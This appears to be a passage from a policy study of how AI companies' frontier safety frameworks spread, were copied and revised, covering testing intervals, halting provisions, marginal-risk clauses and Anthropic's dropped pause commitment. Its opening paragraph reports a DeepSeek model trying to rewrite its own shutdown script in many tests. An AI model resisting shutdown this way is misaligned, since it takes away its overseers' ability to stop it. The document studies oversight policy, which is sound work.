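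The timing is equally ambiguous. About a week before the policy was published, Concordia AI had reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 per cent of tests without external filters, and in 12 per cent with them. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, instead groups the policy with OpenAI's and Anthropic's November safety announcements. But a company is unlikely to design three tiers and a committee in a week or two, so these events probably affected the publication date more than the content.

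Most Chinese developers have published much less. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models released by nine leading Chinese companies between 2021 and September 2026. It could match published safety results to only 31 of them, and nine of those results were available by launch. The companies may have run other tests privately. They can also add safeguards without publishing a framework. In October 2026, Moonshot announced that it had reduced the hacking ability of its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

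Chinese companies can also draw on an official text. TC260, a national standards committee, has issued a general AI safety framework every year since 2024, working with companies and research institutes under the guidance of China's internet regulator. The latest version, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), makes preventing loss of control one of its principles. If more Chinese developers publish frameworks, similarities between them may come from this text rather than from Anthropic or DeepSeek.

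### Who carried the idea

METR has probably been the most active organization outside the companies and governments in spreading safety frameworks. Its surveys sort extracts from the frameworks by topic, so a drafter can quickly see how competitors handled a particular clause. It also offers developers help and has written two example frameworks, one for companies whose models are not yet among the most capable. METR says the examples are illustrations rather than recommendations.

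Templates make copying harder to detect, because two companies can use the same sentence without either copying the other. One of METR's drafts (2025) limits certain security measures to models at least as capable as some openly available model. If that condition appeared in two later frameworks, both companies could have taken it from METR. But the draft dates from August 2025, so it can't explain similarities among the first versions of the twelve frameworks.

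The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has published a brief that lists the components of a safety framework. The British and South Korean governments spread the idea to a wider group of companies. They got promises from G42, Naver and Zhipu on the same day, which Anthropic and METR had no obvious means of doing.

People also moved between these organisations. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before founding METR. Holden Karnofsky wrote a paper on capability thresholds, which METR lists among its resources for developers, and later joined Anthropic. Ideas could have spread through these moves, but it would take drafting records or interviews to establish that any particular clause did.

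### The "race to the top"

Anthropic expected copying from the start and calls its theory a "race to the top". Competition usually gives a company a reason to cut spending on safety. But if one leading developer adopts a visible safeguard and still sells its products, its competitors can no longer say they can't afford it. Customers, employees and governments may ask them why they don't have it. The competitors then match it, and the first company has to do something better to stand out.

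The early dates fit this theory. OpenAI published its framework three months after Anthropic, and Google DeepMind followed five months later. Pressure from British officials may have caused some of this, but they were partly promoting an idea Anthropic had already put into practice.

The theory is worse at explaining the frameworks' quality. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve frameworks and calculated that a company adopting every leading practice its peers already use would score 54 per cent, three times the median. The scores depend on the researchers' own criteria, but a gap that large is hard to reconcile with companies racing to match each other's best clauses. They could have copied those clauses from public documents with almost no drafting work, so the obstacle was more likely the burden of following them.

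Critics also point out that if competitors do follow Anthropic, they may also copy its changes for the worse. Anthropic has dropped its original pledge to pause, and the Future of Life Institute recommends that it reverse changes made in version 3.0. Another criticism is that Anthropic can set an example only by building models as capable as its competitors', which pressures those competitors to move faster.

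Anthropic's defenders can fairly reply that its influence should be judged against a world in which no leading developer had published a framework, rather than against a perfect world. The first frameworks do seem to have made the Seoul commitments easier to write. But this supports only the claim that Anthropic helped frameworks to exist, and the race to the top also requires competitors to copy the demanding parts.

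### How one clause travelled

The rule on how often to retest a model is a good clause to trace because it contains numbers that companies had to choose. A model can become more dangerous after its first tests. Its developer may train a larger successor, or people may find better ways to fine-tune it and connect it to tools.

Anthropic's 2023 policy dealt with both possibilities by requiring new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months. Effective compute is the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in training methods. If Larch trains Heron's successor with twice as much computation and methods that are twice as efficient, effective compute grows fourfold. When Anthropic lengthened the interval to six months in October 2024, it explained that it used calendar time because it could not yet measure improvements from fine-tuning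 and similar techniques.

| Framework | Time between tests | Growth that triggers a test |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Three months | Fourfold, in effective compute |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Three months | Sixfold, in effective compute |
| Naver, June 2024 | Three months | Sixfold, in performance |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Six months | Fourfold, in effective compute |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Six months | No figure |
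| G42, February 2025 | No fixed interval | No figure |

Naver's rule uses the same numbers as Google DeepMind's, three months and a sixfold increase, although it looks like Anthropic's at first. Many organisations do things quarterly, so the shared three-month interval is weak evidence of copying. The sixfold increase is much stronger evidence, because nothing about AI risk makes six a natural choice, and neither the Seoul commitments nor any law required it. Naver published its framework about a month after Google DeepMind, and the two companies are unlikely to have chosen the same pair of numbers independently in that time.

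The sixfold threshold seems to have changed meaning between Google DeepMind's framework and Naver's. Google DeepMind applied it to effective compute. Naver promises a test when "performance is seen to have increased six times", in the English text that METR quotes, and adds that the amount of computing can serve as an indicator. Performance and compute are different quantities, and a model that already scores 20 per cent on a test can't improve its score sixfold, however much computation its developer adds. Naver's clause would seldom apply if read literally, though its staff may use compute and get much the same result as Google DeepMind.

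The sixfold trigger would also rarely prompt a test before the three-month interval did. Steady growth would have to exceed 1,296-fold a year (6⁴) for that to happen. A sudden jump, such as one from a much larger new model, could still set off the trigger.

Google DeepMind has since dropped both numbers. Its 2025 framework calls for a new assessment when a model has "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Naver's numbers were still in place when METR compiled its extracts in December 2025. Watson would expect a recipient to keep a rule in this way after the donor had abandoned it.

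Microsoft probably took its testing interval from Anthropic, but the evidence is weaker. Microsoft repeats its initial tests "at least every six months" to check for improvements from fine-tuning and tools. Anthropic had adopted the same interval for the same reason four months earlier. Both companies also start with a quick assessment and do a fuller one only if the results warrant it. But six months is a common interval, and a two-stage test is an obvious way to save money. The European code also uses six months, for updating reports on a company's most capable models.

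G42 kept the two stages but replaced the timetable with a comparison. If its model does worse on relevant public benchmarks than another organisation's model, and testers have found that model definitely below a danger threshold, G42 presumes that its own model is below the threshold too. This suits a company whose models are behind the leaders, because it avoids repeating expensive tests, but it relies on the other organisation's tests being sound. G42 also says it may test in Arabic or Hindi when a model is designed for those languages, a detail that is not in Anthropic's policy.

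### Shared phrases

The longest distinctive match in METR's extracts is between OpenAI and Microsoft. For its highest biological and chemical threshold, OpenAI asks whether a model can enable an expert to "develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector". Microsoft asks whether a model meaningfully improves an expert's ability to "develop a highly dangerous novel threat". The six shared words would just meet the stricter test that Katelouzou and Siems applied to stewardship codes.

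OpenAI was almost certainly the donor, since its 2023 framework already contained the phrase. That version also graded risks as low, medium, high or critical, the same four grades Microsoft uses. OpenAI reduced its scale to high and critical in April 2025, two months after Microsoft published its framework. Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI and had good reason to know OpenAI's framework well.

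Other similarities are less conclusive. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "Critical Capability Levels", while Amazon has "Critical Capability Thresholds". Anthropic tells its testers to use enough resources "to extrapolate to realistic attackers", and Microsoft wants the resources used in testing "extrapolated out" to those that attackers would have. The wording is unusual, so Microsoft's drafters may well have consulted Anthropic's policy, although they didn't copy the sentence.

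Many other passages have little in common. The framework from Cohere, which sells mainly to businesses, covers malware and illegal discrimination. Magic promised to run a full set of dangerous-capability tests once its models scored above 50 per cent on a public coding benchmark. Meta begins with catastrophic outcomes and asks whether its model would "uniquely enable" them. OpenAI later drew on Meta's framework, so ideas have also moved from a later adopter to an earlier one.

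These comparisons could overstate or understate copying. METR put extracts side by side because they dealt with the same subject, which makes similarities easy to notice but leaves out any sentences copied elsewhere in a framework. Researchers could run all the frameworks through plagiarism-detection software, as Katelouzou and Siems did. They should include superseded versions, because comparing only the current texts would miss the link between Naver and Google DeepMind.

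### Copying or common pressure

Common pressure explains the timing of publication better than copying does. It can also explain why so many frameworks have thresholds and plans for what to do if they are exceeded, since the Seoul commitments included both. It can't explain why Naver chose sixfold growth or why Microsoft used OpenAI's phrase. Companies seem to have written frameworks largely because governments asked for them, and to have borrowed some of the contents from earlier frameworks.

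Watson's theory correctly predicts rapid spread. Twelve companies published frameworks in about seventeen months, a much faster spread than that of stewardship codes. But the theory does not explain why the spread stopped after February 2025, or why several companies promised a framework and didn't produce one. Some may have had little use for one. Inflection, for example, signed the commitments two months after Microsoft had hired most of its staff.

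Google DeepMind and OpenAI are the donors among the first twelve that can be identified with some confidence, and Anthropic is a likely third. All three are prestigious, as Watson would expect, but they were also the only companies with frameworks before the Seoul summit. A drafter at Naver in June 2024 had hardly anyone else to copy. DeepSeek had a much wider choice in 2026, and the framework it refers to is Chinese.

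The evidence mostly goes against the prediction that recipients would keep much of the donor's wording. The matching passages in METR's extracts are mostly short, and G42, Cohere and DeepSeek adapted their frameworks to their own products or customers. Frequent rewriting of this kind counts against Watson's view. It fits better with the view that recipients can adapt what they borrow, though it doesn't show that the adapted clauses work.

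If companies copy frameworks to look legitimate, new frameworks should appear around summits and when regulation seems likely. They did so in February 2025 and again in 2026. The companies that signed in Seoul but never published a framework also fit this explanation, because they had already received public credit for promising one. But the dates are weak evidence of motive, since a company that sincerely wanted a framework might also have finished it just before the deadline.

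## Which protective provisions survived copying and revision

A company that adapts a borrowed framework to its own products can also leave out whatever it finds inconvenient. In December 2025, METR looked for nine elements in the twelve published frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the only companies with frameworks before the Seoul summit, each had all nine. The frameworks with gaps all came from the nine companies that adopted theirs later.

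| Element | All twelve companies | Nine later adopters |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | 12 | 9 |
| Procedure for updating the policy | 12 | 9 |
| Safeguards for released models | 12 | 9 |
| Protection of the model from theft | 11 | 8 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | 6 |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | 6 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 | 6 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | 5 |
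| Full elicitation of capabilities | 7 | 4 |

Only the two halting provisions can stop work directly. The later adopters included them in 11 of 18 possible cases (61 per cent) and the other seven elements in 51 of 63 (81 per cent). This is roughly what one would expect if companies copy frameworks to look legitimate. Two of the elements that every company has are also easy to satisfy, since METR counts an intention to set up oversight as accountability, and any company can promise to revise its own policy. Safeguards for released models cost substantial money, but companies also need them to avoid embarrassment over their products.

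Full elicitation, which means testing a model in a way that doesn't underestimate what it can do, doesn't fit the pattern. It is the rarest element even though it can't stop a launch by itself. Capability thresholds and testing schedules don't fit either, since they are no more common than conditions for halting a release. Elicitation requires skilled testers, so a company might leave it out because it is poorly prepared. That could explain why Magic, a start-up, left it out, but xAI and NVIDIA did too, and they can afford testers. Companies might also avoid elicitation because thorough tests are more likely to produce a result that would trigger the halting provisions.

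All twelve companies have signed the Seoul commitments, some after the summit, and so promised to halt both development and release in extreme cases. Only six of their frameworks contain both halting provisions, five contain one, and Cohere's contains neither. Naver's framework has conditions for halting a release and NVIDIA's has conditions for halting development, but METR found no capability thresholds in either, so it is unclear what would trigger a halt.

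### How strong the provisions are

METR recorded only whether each provision was present. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, tried to measure the strength of the same twelve companies' commitments. The researchers took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power and sorted them into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance. A framework scored 0 per cent on a criterion it didn't mention, 50 per cent for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100 per cent for an exemplary one. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than a firm commitment such as "we will".

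Anthropic scored highest overall at 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI at 33, G42 at 24, Meta at 21, Google DeepMind at 20, Microsoft and Amazon at 18 each, xAI and NVIDIA at 16 each, Magic at 11, Naver at 10 and Cohere at 8. The median was 18 per cent. The researchers deliberately chose an ambitious standard, so the low scores don't by themselves show negligence. The study discloses that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which is a reason for caution about G42's third place.

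The halting provisions look weaker in the study than in METR's count. No company scored above 50 per cent for a policy of stopping development when safeguards fall short. Of the eight companies that METR credits with such a provision, five scored 25 per cent or less. xAI scored 50 per cent, although METR doesn't count its framework as including such a provision. xAI says it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable", and careful readers can evidently disagree about whether that is a commitment.

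Testing schedules show a similar gap. METR found nine schedules, but SaferAI gave seven of the twelve companies 10 per cent or less for how often they promise to test. Naver scored 90 per cent because its framework gives specific numbers, even though its sixfold trigger would seldom apply if read literally. SaferAI acknowledges that its criteria reward a company for having a process, not for designing it well.

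A company that adopted all its peers' best practices could score 54 per cent. This figure combines the highest score on each criterion, using the same weights, and it varies considerably between the four groups.

| Group of criteria | Median company | Best practice from every company combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
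| Analysing risks | 17% | 39% |

The researchers suggest that the gaps have different causes. Nobody yet has good methods for calculating how likely an AI model is to contribute to a catastrophe, so there is little to copy. But banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors, and some AI companies have equivalents that most of the others could copy but haven't.

The governance scores give some support to Kahn-Freund's argument that rules which redistribute power are the hardest to transplant. The missing provisions are mostly ones that would limit what executives can do. Eight companies scored zero for having an executive in charge of risk, and nine scored 10 per cent or less for oversight by a board risk committee. All twelve scored zero for promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. By contrast, ten scored at least 50 per cent for a defined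 procedure for deciding whether to proceed with a model. Such a procedure can leave the decision with the same executives. OpenAI, for example, scored 90 per cent on advisory committees for its Safety Advisory Group, but the company's leaders can make decisions without the group.

Large companies may describe some of these controls in other documents. Microsoft's framework refers to its existing internal audit, and an older company has less need to describe its board in a safety policy. The pattern is therefore better evidence of what companies promise in their frameworks than of who holds power inside the companies.

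### Ambitious promises from less advanced companies

SaferAI considers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI the five most advanced companies, but other companies earned the highest score on 16 of the 65 criteria. G42 promises annual external audits of its compliance, and NVIDIA promises regular safety drills. Amazon describes its security measures over nearly three pages and names specific encryption standards.

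The study offers two interpretations. One is that the leading developers may have something to learn from these companies. The other is that companies with less capable models may face less pressure to do what their frameworks describe, which makes an ambitious framework easier to publish. For example, if Larch never trains a model that could help someone make a pathogen, it will never have to act on a promise to withhold one.

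The right interpretation probably depends on the provision. A company that keeps a promise to use encryption and run annual audits has to pay for them whether or not it has a dangerous model. Amazon, which runs a large cloud business, had reason to develop strong security long before it wrote a framework. A halting provision costs nothing until a model triggers it, so the second interpretation is more convincing there. The researchers recommend checking whether companies with stronger commitments also have better documented practices.

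The study's scores can't settle this because they cover only the text of the frameworks. A company with careful staff and a short policy could score below a careless company with a detailed one. According to the study, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, a document describing a model and its test results, although it had promised in its framework to share such results.

### Revisions at xAI, Google DeepMind and OpenAI

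xAI was one of two companies that revised their frameworks while SaferAI was scoring them. It published a draft in February 2025 and a final version in August. In the draft, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards, but in the final version it said only that it "may" give vetted outsiders or government agencies unredacted copies of its publications. The draft's commitment to notify law enforcement "immediately" in an emergency became "may notify". xAI also removed specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, which it had released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattack.

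xAI gave no clear reason for the changes, and the order of events looks bad, although a draft is not a commitment and companies often soften drafts after lawyers read them. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI was among the companies that published fuller frameworks in 2026, so it may have closed some of these gaps.

Google DeepMind's changes between version 2.0 of February 2025 and version 3.0 of September 2025 affected a policy already in force:

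- **AI research.** Version 2.0 gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of a dangerous acceleration. Version 3.0 refers only to "substantially accelerating from historical rates".
- **Cyberattack.** Two thresholds with numerical benchmarks became one general threshold.
- **Safety cases.** A safety case is a structured argument that a model's risks are acceptable. Google DeepMind had said that it "will" update these arguments through testing and revised threat models. It now said that it "may" do so if monitoring after release made this necessary.
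- **Oversight.** The names of three internal councils gave way to "appropriate governance function".

Google DeepMind (2025) said it had "sharpened" its threshold definitions to identify the most critical threats, but SaferAI concluded that the definitions had become less precise. On AI research, SaferAI is right, because an outsider could at least try to check whether progress has doubled. Other parts of version 3.0 were stricter than OpenAI's policy. It covers harmful manipulation, which OpenAI had stopped tracking in its framework five months earlier.

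Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (April 2026) reversed some of the loss. It added a governance section and a lower tier of thresholds for risks that are significant but not severe, including one for a model's stealth and situational awareness. It also removed the words "for example", which had introduced Version 3.0's conditions for accepting a model's risks, so the conditions are now requirements.

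But the rule on retesting became looser. Under version 3.1, new capabilities or better performance now require a new risk assessment only if Google DeepMind also believes they could undermine its reasons for considering the model acceptable. A critical review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judges the update an improvement overall, but calls the governance section thin and objects that the framework still depends on the company's internal judgement.

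OpenAI's 2025 revision also had a mixed effect. The 2023 framework had set up a dedicated team to look for new kinds of risk, and SaferAI found no equivalent in the 2025 version. But the new version described the safeguards for High models in more detail. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says that most of the safeguards point in a sensible direction, but that OpenAI doesn't explain how much assurance would be enough.

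### How Anthropic dropped its pause commitment

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, stated that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety measures fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). The commitment survived three revisions, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still included a promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

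Anthropic weakened smaller requirements first. Its 2023 policy had called for a sixfold safety buffer, so that tests would give warning well before a model reached a threshold. Google DeepMind may have taken its sixfold testing trigger from this buffer. In October 2024, when Anthropic relaxed its testing deadline, it admitted that it had not designed one of its sets of tests to establish the buffer. It replaced the fixed buffer with informal estimates. In May 2025, the month it first activated its third level of safeguards, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of model thieves that this level had to stop. It explained that its main worry at this level was large numbers of people getting past a model's safeguards, and that stolen models mattered less.

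Version 3.0, of February 2026, removed the general commitment to pause. Anthropic gave several reasons in public:

- **Ambiguous tests.** Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But passing these tests didn't prove that the risk was high, and a long laboratory study also gave ambiguous results. More powerful models became available before such studies finished.
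- **Slow governments.** Anthropic had hoped that governments would act once models reached dangerous thresholds. In the United States, politicians had instead become more interested in competitiveness and growth.
- **Requirements that one company can't meet.** A report by the research organisation RAND describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

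Anthropic also argued that if it paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace while it lost the ability to do useful safety research. It noted that it could have kept the commitment by defining the higher safety levels loosely enough to make compliance easy, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose. That is a fair point, since a company that cared only about appearances might well have preferred a pause commitment that nothing could trigger.

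The argument is strongest where competitors are close behind and equally capable, since a pause would then barely reduce the total risk. It is weaker as a reason to drop the commitment in advance, because the feared situation "has not yet arisen", according to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The commitment had also been a useful signal. If Larch promises to pause whatever its competitors do, governments can see that at least one company considers the danger serious enough to justify losing sales. They learn less from a promise to pause only when Larch is ahead or when everyone else is careful too.

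Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. Some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. The person who led the rewrite replied in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that readers had wrongly come to see the policy as committing the company to pause alone. Commenters on that post at LessWrong, a discussion forum, disagreed over an earlier description of such policies, which promised to delay AI development "if needed" without mentioning competitors but also discussed escape clauses. The 2023 and 2025 policy texts support the critics on the main point, since both state the duty to pause in general terms.

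Anthropic replaced the pause with requirements to disclose more. It must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, as well as a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public goals rather than "hard commitments". An outside expert must review any risk report that covers highly capable models if Anthropic has removed important details from the public version.

Anthropic then made four updates by July 2026. One clarified that it could still pause in any circumstances. Another gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from the board, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, so not every provision companies add leaves executives in control. The July update reduced internal disclosure by requiring Anthropic to show fully unredacted reports to at least 200 employees instead of all regular staff.

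The July update also narrowed the threshold for automated AI research, which defines the "highly capable" models that trigger the required outside review and Anthropic's two remaining commitments to delay. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI dramatically accelerates progress. Under the revised text, the second condition isn't met while overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI. Anthropic argues that a steady trend is likely to continue. But a company could depend heavily on AI to do its research for a long time without meeting the second condition.

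On 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused at least in part, stopping the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The essay announcing this, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), still called a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable". The weaker text evidently didn't prevent the company from holding models back.

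### The marginal-risk clause

While the pause commitment disappeared, marginal-risk clauses spread among the leading developers. Anthropic had one before it removed the pause. SaferAI quotes the clause from version 2.2, which said Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protection, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". The change logs for the two 2025 updates don't list the clause as an addition, so it probably dates from October 2024 or earlier. Anthropic's duty to pause was therefore never quite as unconditional as its summary suggested.

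OpenAI introduced its clause in April 2025. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists it among the changes from the 2023 version, as a way to respond to shifts in what other developers do. Google DeepMind followed five months later with *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025). In Version 2.0, the company had already warned that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Version 3.0 turned this general warning into a factor in release decisions, stating that if equally capable models are already public and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our release is likely low".

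Meta makes the comparison earlier. Its 2025 framework bases its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. If a competitor's model already enables the same attack, Meta's model doesn't cross the threshold, so Meta has no safeguards to relax. DeepSeek's 2026 policy also sets its tiers by comparison with other companies' models. A model that needs ethics committee approval today could qualify for standard procedures next year only because someone else had released a better one.

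| Framework | What a competitor's model can change | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Anthropic may lower its required safeguards | The competitor has passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| OpenAI, version 2 | OpenAI may adjust its requirements | Confirm the change, announce it, avoid a meaningful rise in overall risk, and stay more protective than the competitor |
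| Google DeepMind, versions 3.0 and 3.1 | A release may count as adding little risk | The competitor's model is similarly capable and has few safeguards |
| Meta, 2025 | A model may not cross the threshold at all | The attack is already possible without Meta's model |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Anthropic may justify going ahead although risk across the industry is high | Publish a comparison with competitors; the board and trust must approve if the argument plays a major role |

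The conditions determine how far standards could fall. Suppose outside testers need 40 hours to get past Larch's safeguards and 30 hours to get past Alder's, and a third company releases an equally dangerous model whose safeguards fail within two hours. Under OpenAI's conditions, Larch and Alder could weaken their safeguards until they lasted only slightly longer than two hours, provided they judged that this barely affected the overall risk. They could not go lower until some company did so first. Google DeepMind's clause has no such explicit minimum for safeguards against misuse. Under its framework, security against theft is adequate if it matches what others apply to similar models.

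SaferAI notes that some researchers fear such clauses will weaken safeguards across the industry. The Frontier Model Forum replies that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage when others proceed with weaker safeguards. Both concerns are reasonable, but the first is more serious for harms that become more likely with every unguarded model. A second model that helps novices make a pathogen could add substantial risk, because it may reach customers who never used the first, work in another language or be easier to use.

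Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework keeps the clause almost word for word and also applies the matching security test to its new lower tier. The framework uses the safeguards on other public models to justify a release only when the risk is misuse, not when the model is dangerously good at AI research. OpenAI's clause was still in force when the company began rewriting its framework in August 2026.

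The three leading developers adopted these clauses within about a year of each other. This isn't good evidence of copying, because the wording differs and all three were competing for the same customers. OpenAI promises to announce any reduction, but Google DeepMind's clause includes no such promise. If Google DeepMind did borrow the idea, it left out the condition that outsiders could most easily check.

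### Is revision a form of learning?

The companies' main defence of their revisions is that nobody knew how to write these policies in 2023 and that good policies should change with experience. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* attributes the 2024 revision to a year's experience and to practices from other high-risk industries. Google DeepMind says its framework is based on "early and evolving research". The person who led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite thought some old requirements had distorted the company's safety work.

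Some revisions fit this explanation well. Anthropic's original policy called for stronger safeguards if a model could copy itself and survive on its own. The company later decided that the level of this ability it had first chosen didn't justify those safeguards, and made it a trigger for further testing instead. At the same time, it added a threshold for the ability to speed up AI research, which it had come to see as more dangerous. In 2025 it added another for models that could help a state build weapons. A company that only wanted to reduce its obligations would have had little reason to add either threshold.

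But companies have loosened more rules than they have tightened. If they were only correcting mistakes, they should have found about as many rules that were too lenient as too strict. Anthropic loosened its testing deadline and its buffer after failing to meet them, and removed the pause requirement before the higher safety levels could trigger it. Google DeepMind and xAI replaced several specific promises with vaguer ones. Most of the additions since 2025 concern reports, reviews and governance, which make a company's decisions easier to examine but seldom determine them.

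This supports the prediction that companies weaken burdensome promises soonest when outsiders can check them. It counts against Watson's expectation that borrowed text will persist even when it fits badly. However, this is a loose test, because nobody classified the provisions by burden and ease of checking before looking at the revisions. The companies that revise most openly also provide the most evidence that can be used against them. SaferAI could examine Anthropic's reasons for dropping the pause because Anthropic published them, whereas outsiders had to find many of Google DeepMind's and xAI's changes by comparing documents.

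Anthropic's roadmap offers some evidence that softer goals can still lead to work. One goal was to build an internal system that could get past Anthropic's safeguards against biological and chemical weapons at least as well as all the outside researchers the company pays to find weaknesses in them. Anthropic met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. Anthropic chose the goal, set the deadline and assessed the result itself, and missing the deadline would not have delayed a release.

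## Whether adopted frameworks change what companies do

How strict a framework is doesn't determine how cautiously a company acts. To find out whether a framework changed a decision, outsiders have to compare what it required with what the company did, then consider what else could explain the company's conduct. Most cases with enough public evidence to attempt this come from Anthropic and OpenAI.

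### Biological safeguards in 2025

In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all released models with stronger safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. The safeguards included tighter security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring, according to Bengio and colleagues.

Anthropic activated stronger safeguards in May, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its policy required them for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain such weapons, and for any model that Anthropic could not show was below this threshold. Anthropic said it had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 was over the threshold. The safeguards included classifiers, which are separate AI systems that block dangerous questions and answers, and more than 100 security controls.

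This is probably the best evidence that a framework has changed a decision. When test results are ambiguous, managers can easily persuade themselves that a model is safe enough, and Anthropic had settled in its policy beforehand that doubt would count against release. It also accepted drawbacks, since the classifiers use computing power and sometimes block legitimate biologists. However, Anthropic chose the threshold, ran the tests and designed the safeguards itself. In the same month, it narrowed the list of thieves its security had to stop. A company with Anthropic's staff and reputation might have added classifiers without a written policy, and there is little public evidence that the work delayed the launch.

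OpenAI's case is similar, but its framework was less demanding. In June 2025 the company announced that its models were approaching the High threshold for biology and described the safeguards it was preparing. OpenAI commits in its framework to starting this work once a model seems likely to cross a threshold, even before a formal decision. In July it released ChatGPT agent and treated it as having reached the High threshold, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could give a novice meaningful help.

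OpenAI's framework doesn't require the company to assume the worst when deciding whether a model has reached a threshold. Under OpenAI's text, if a laboratory study of Heron is inconclusive, Larch's reviewers can order more research or make a judgement, whereas Anthropic's 2025 policy would have required the safeguards in the meantime. OpenAI nevertheless did roughly what Anthropic's rule would have required, two months after Anthropic had done it. It may have followed Anthropic's example, or both companies may have listened to the same biosecurity experts. Comparing only the two texts would not have revealed this similarity in the companies' behaviour.

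Later adopters have fewer comparable cases. Amazon tested its Nova Premier model under its own framework in 2025, using automated tests, experts who tried to misuse the model, and studies of how much the model helped people. It concluded that Nova Premier was safe to release. The framework may have led Amazon to pay for tests it would otherwise have skipped, but it didn't change the release.

xAI came closer. In August 2025 it described filters that block requests about biological and chemical weapons in Grok 4. That is the same kind of safeguard as Anthropic's classifiers. But xAI published the description about six weeks after releasing the model, and its framework was still a draft at the time of the launch, so it is hard to credit the framework with the filters.

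### Late reports and missed deadlines

Outsiders can check a deadline more easily than a judgement about biological risk. Anthropic disclosed that it had completed its tests three days late, which was a small lapse. In its draft framework of February 2025, xAI promised a final version within three months, but it took six. In 2023 Google promised the White House that it would publish safety reports for significant new models. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later.

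OpenAI avoided a similar problem through its definition of a frontier model. On 14 April 2025 it released GPT-4.1 without a separate safety report, saying that the model was not a frontier model. When it introduced its revised framework the next day, it promised to keep publishing its findings "with each frontier model release". OpenAI had more capable models at the time, so the omission may have made little difference to safety. But a company can control how often it has to report if it decides which models count as frontier. Teubner's theory predicts this kind of adjustment when a rule affects a company's business.

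Companies publish safety reports late, even though a report costs far less than a halt in development. When a report is due on launch day, the launch has to wait until staff have finished testing and written up the results. A promise to publish by launch day is therefore a mild halting provision, and the view that companies copy rules to look legitimate predicts that they will find such provisions inconvenient.

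In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies' publicly disclosed behaviour against a detailed rubric based on eight commitments from 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was 53 per cent. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could copy to run it. They averaged 17 per cent on that commitment. Eleven companies scored zero, so the other five averaged about 54 per cent.

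A company that scored zero may still have guarded its weights well and preferred not to describe its defences to thieves. The study measures what companies disclose about keeping their promises, which is only partial evidence of whether they keep them. Wang and colleagues recommend that AI companies disclose how they meet each commitment, in a form that others can verify.

Their study also covers promises that are older than most safety frameworks and often vaguer. It gives some idea of how well AI companies document compliance with voluntary promises in general, but it can't show whether adopting a framework improves that documentation.

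### OpenAI and the Critical threshold

The hardest test of a framework so far came in August 2026, over OpenAI's duty to "halt further development" of a model at the Critical threshold. OpenAI had said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had noted in April 2025 that the response to Critical models was still unspecified.

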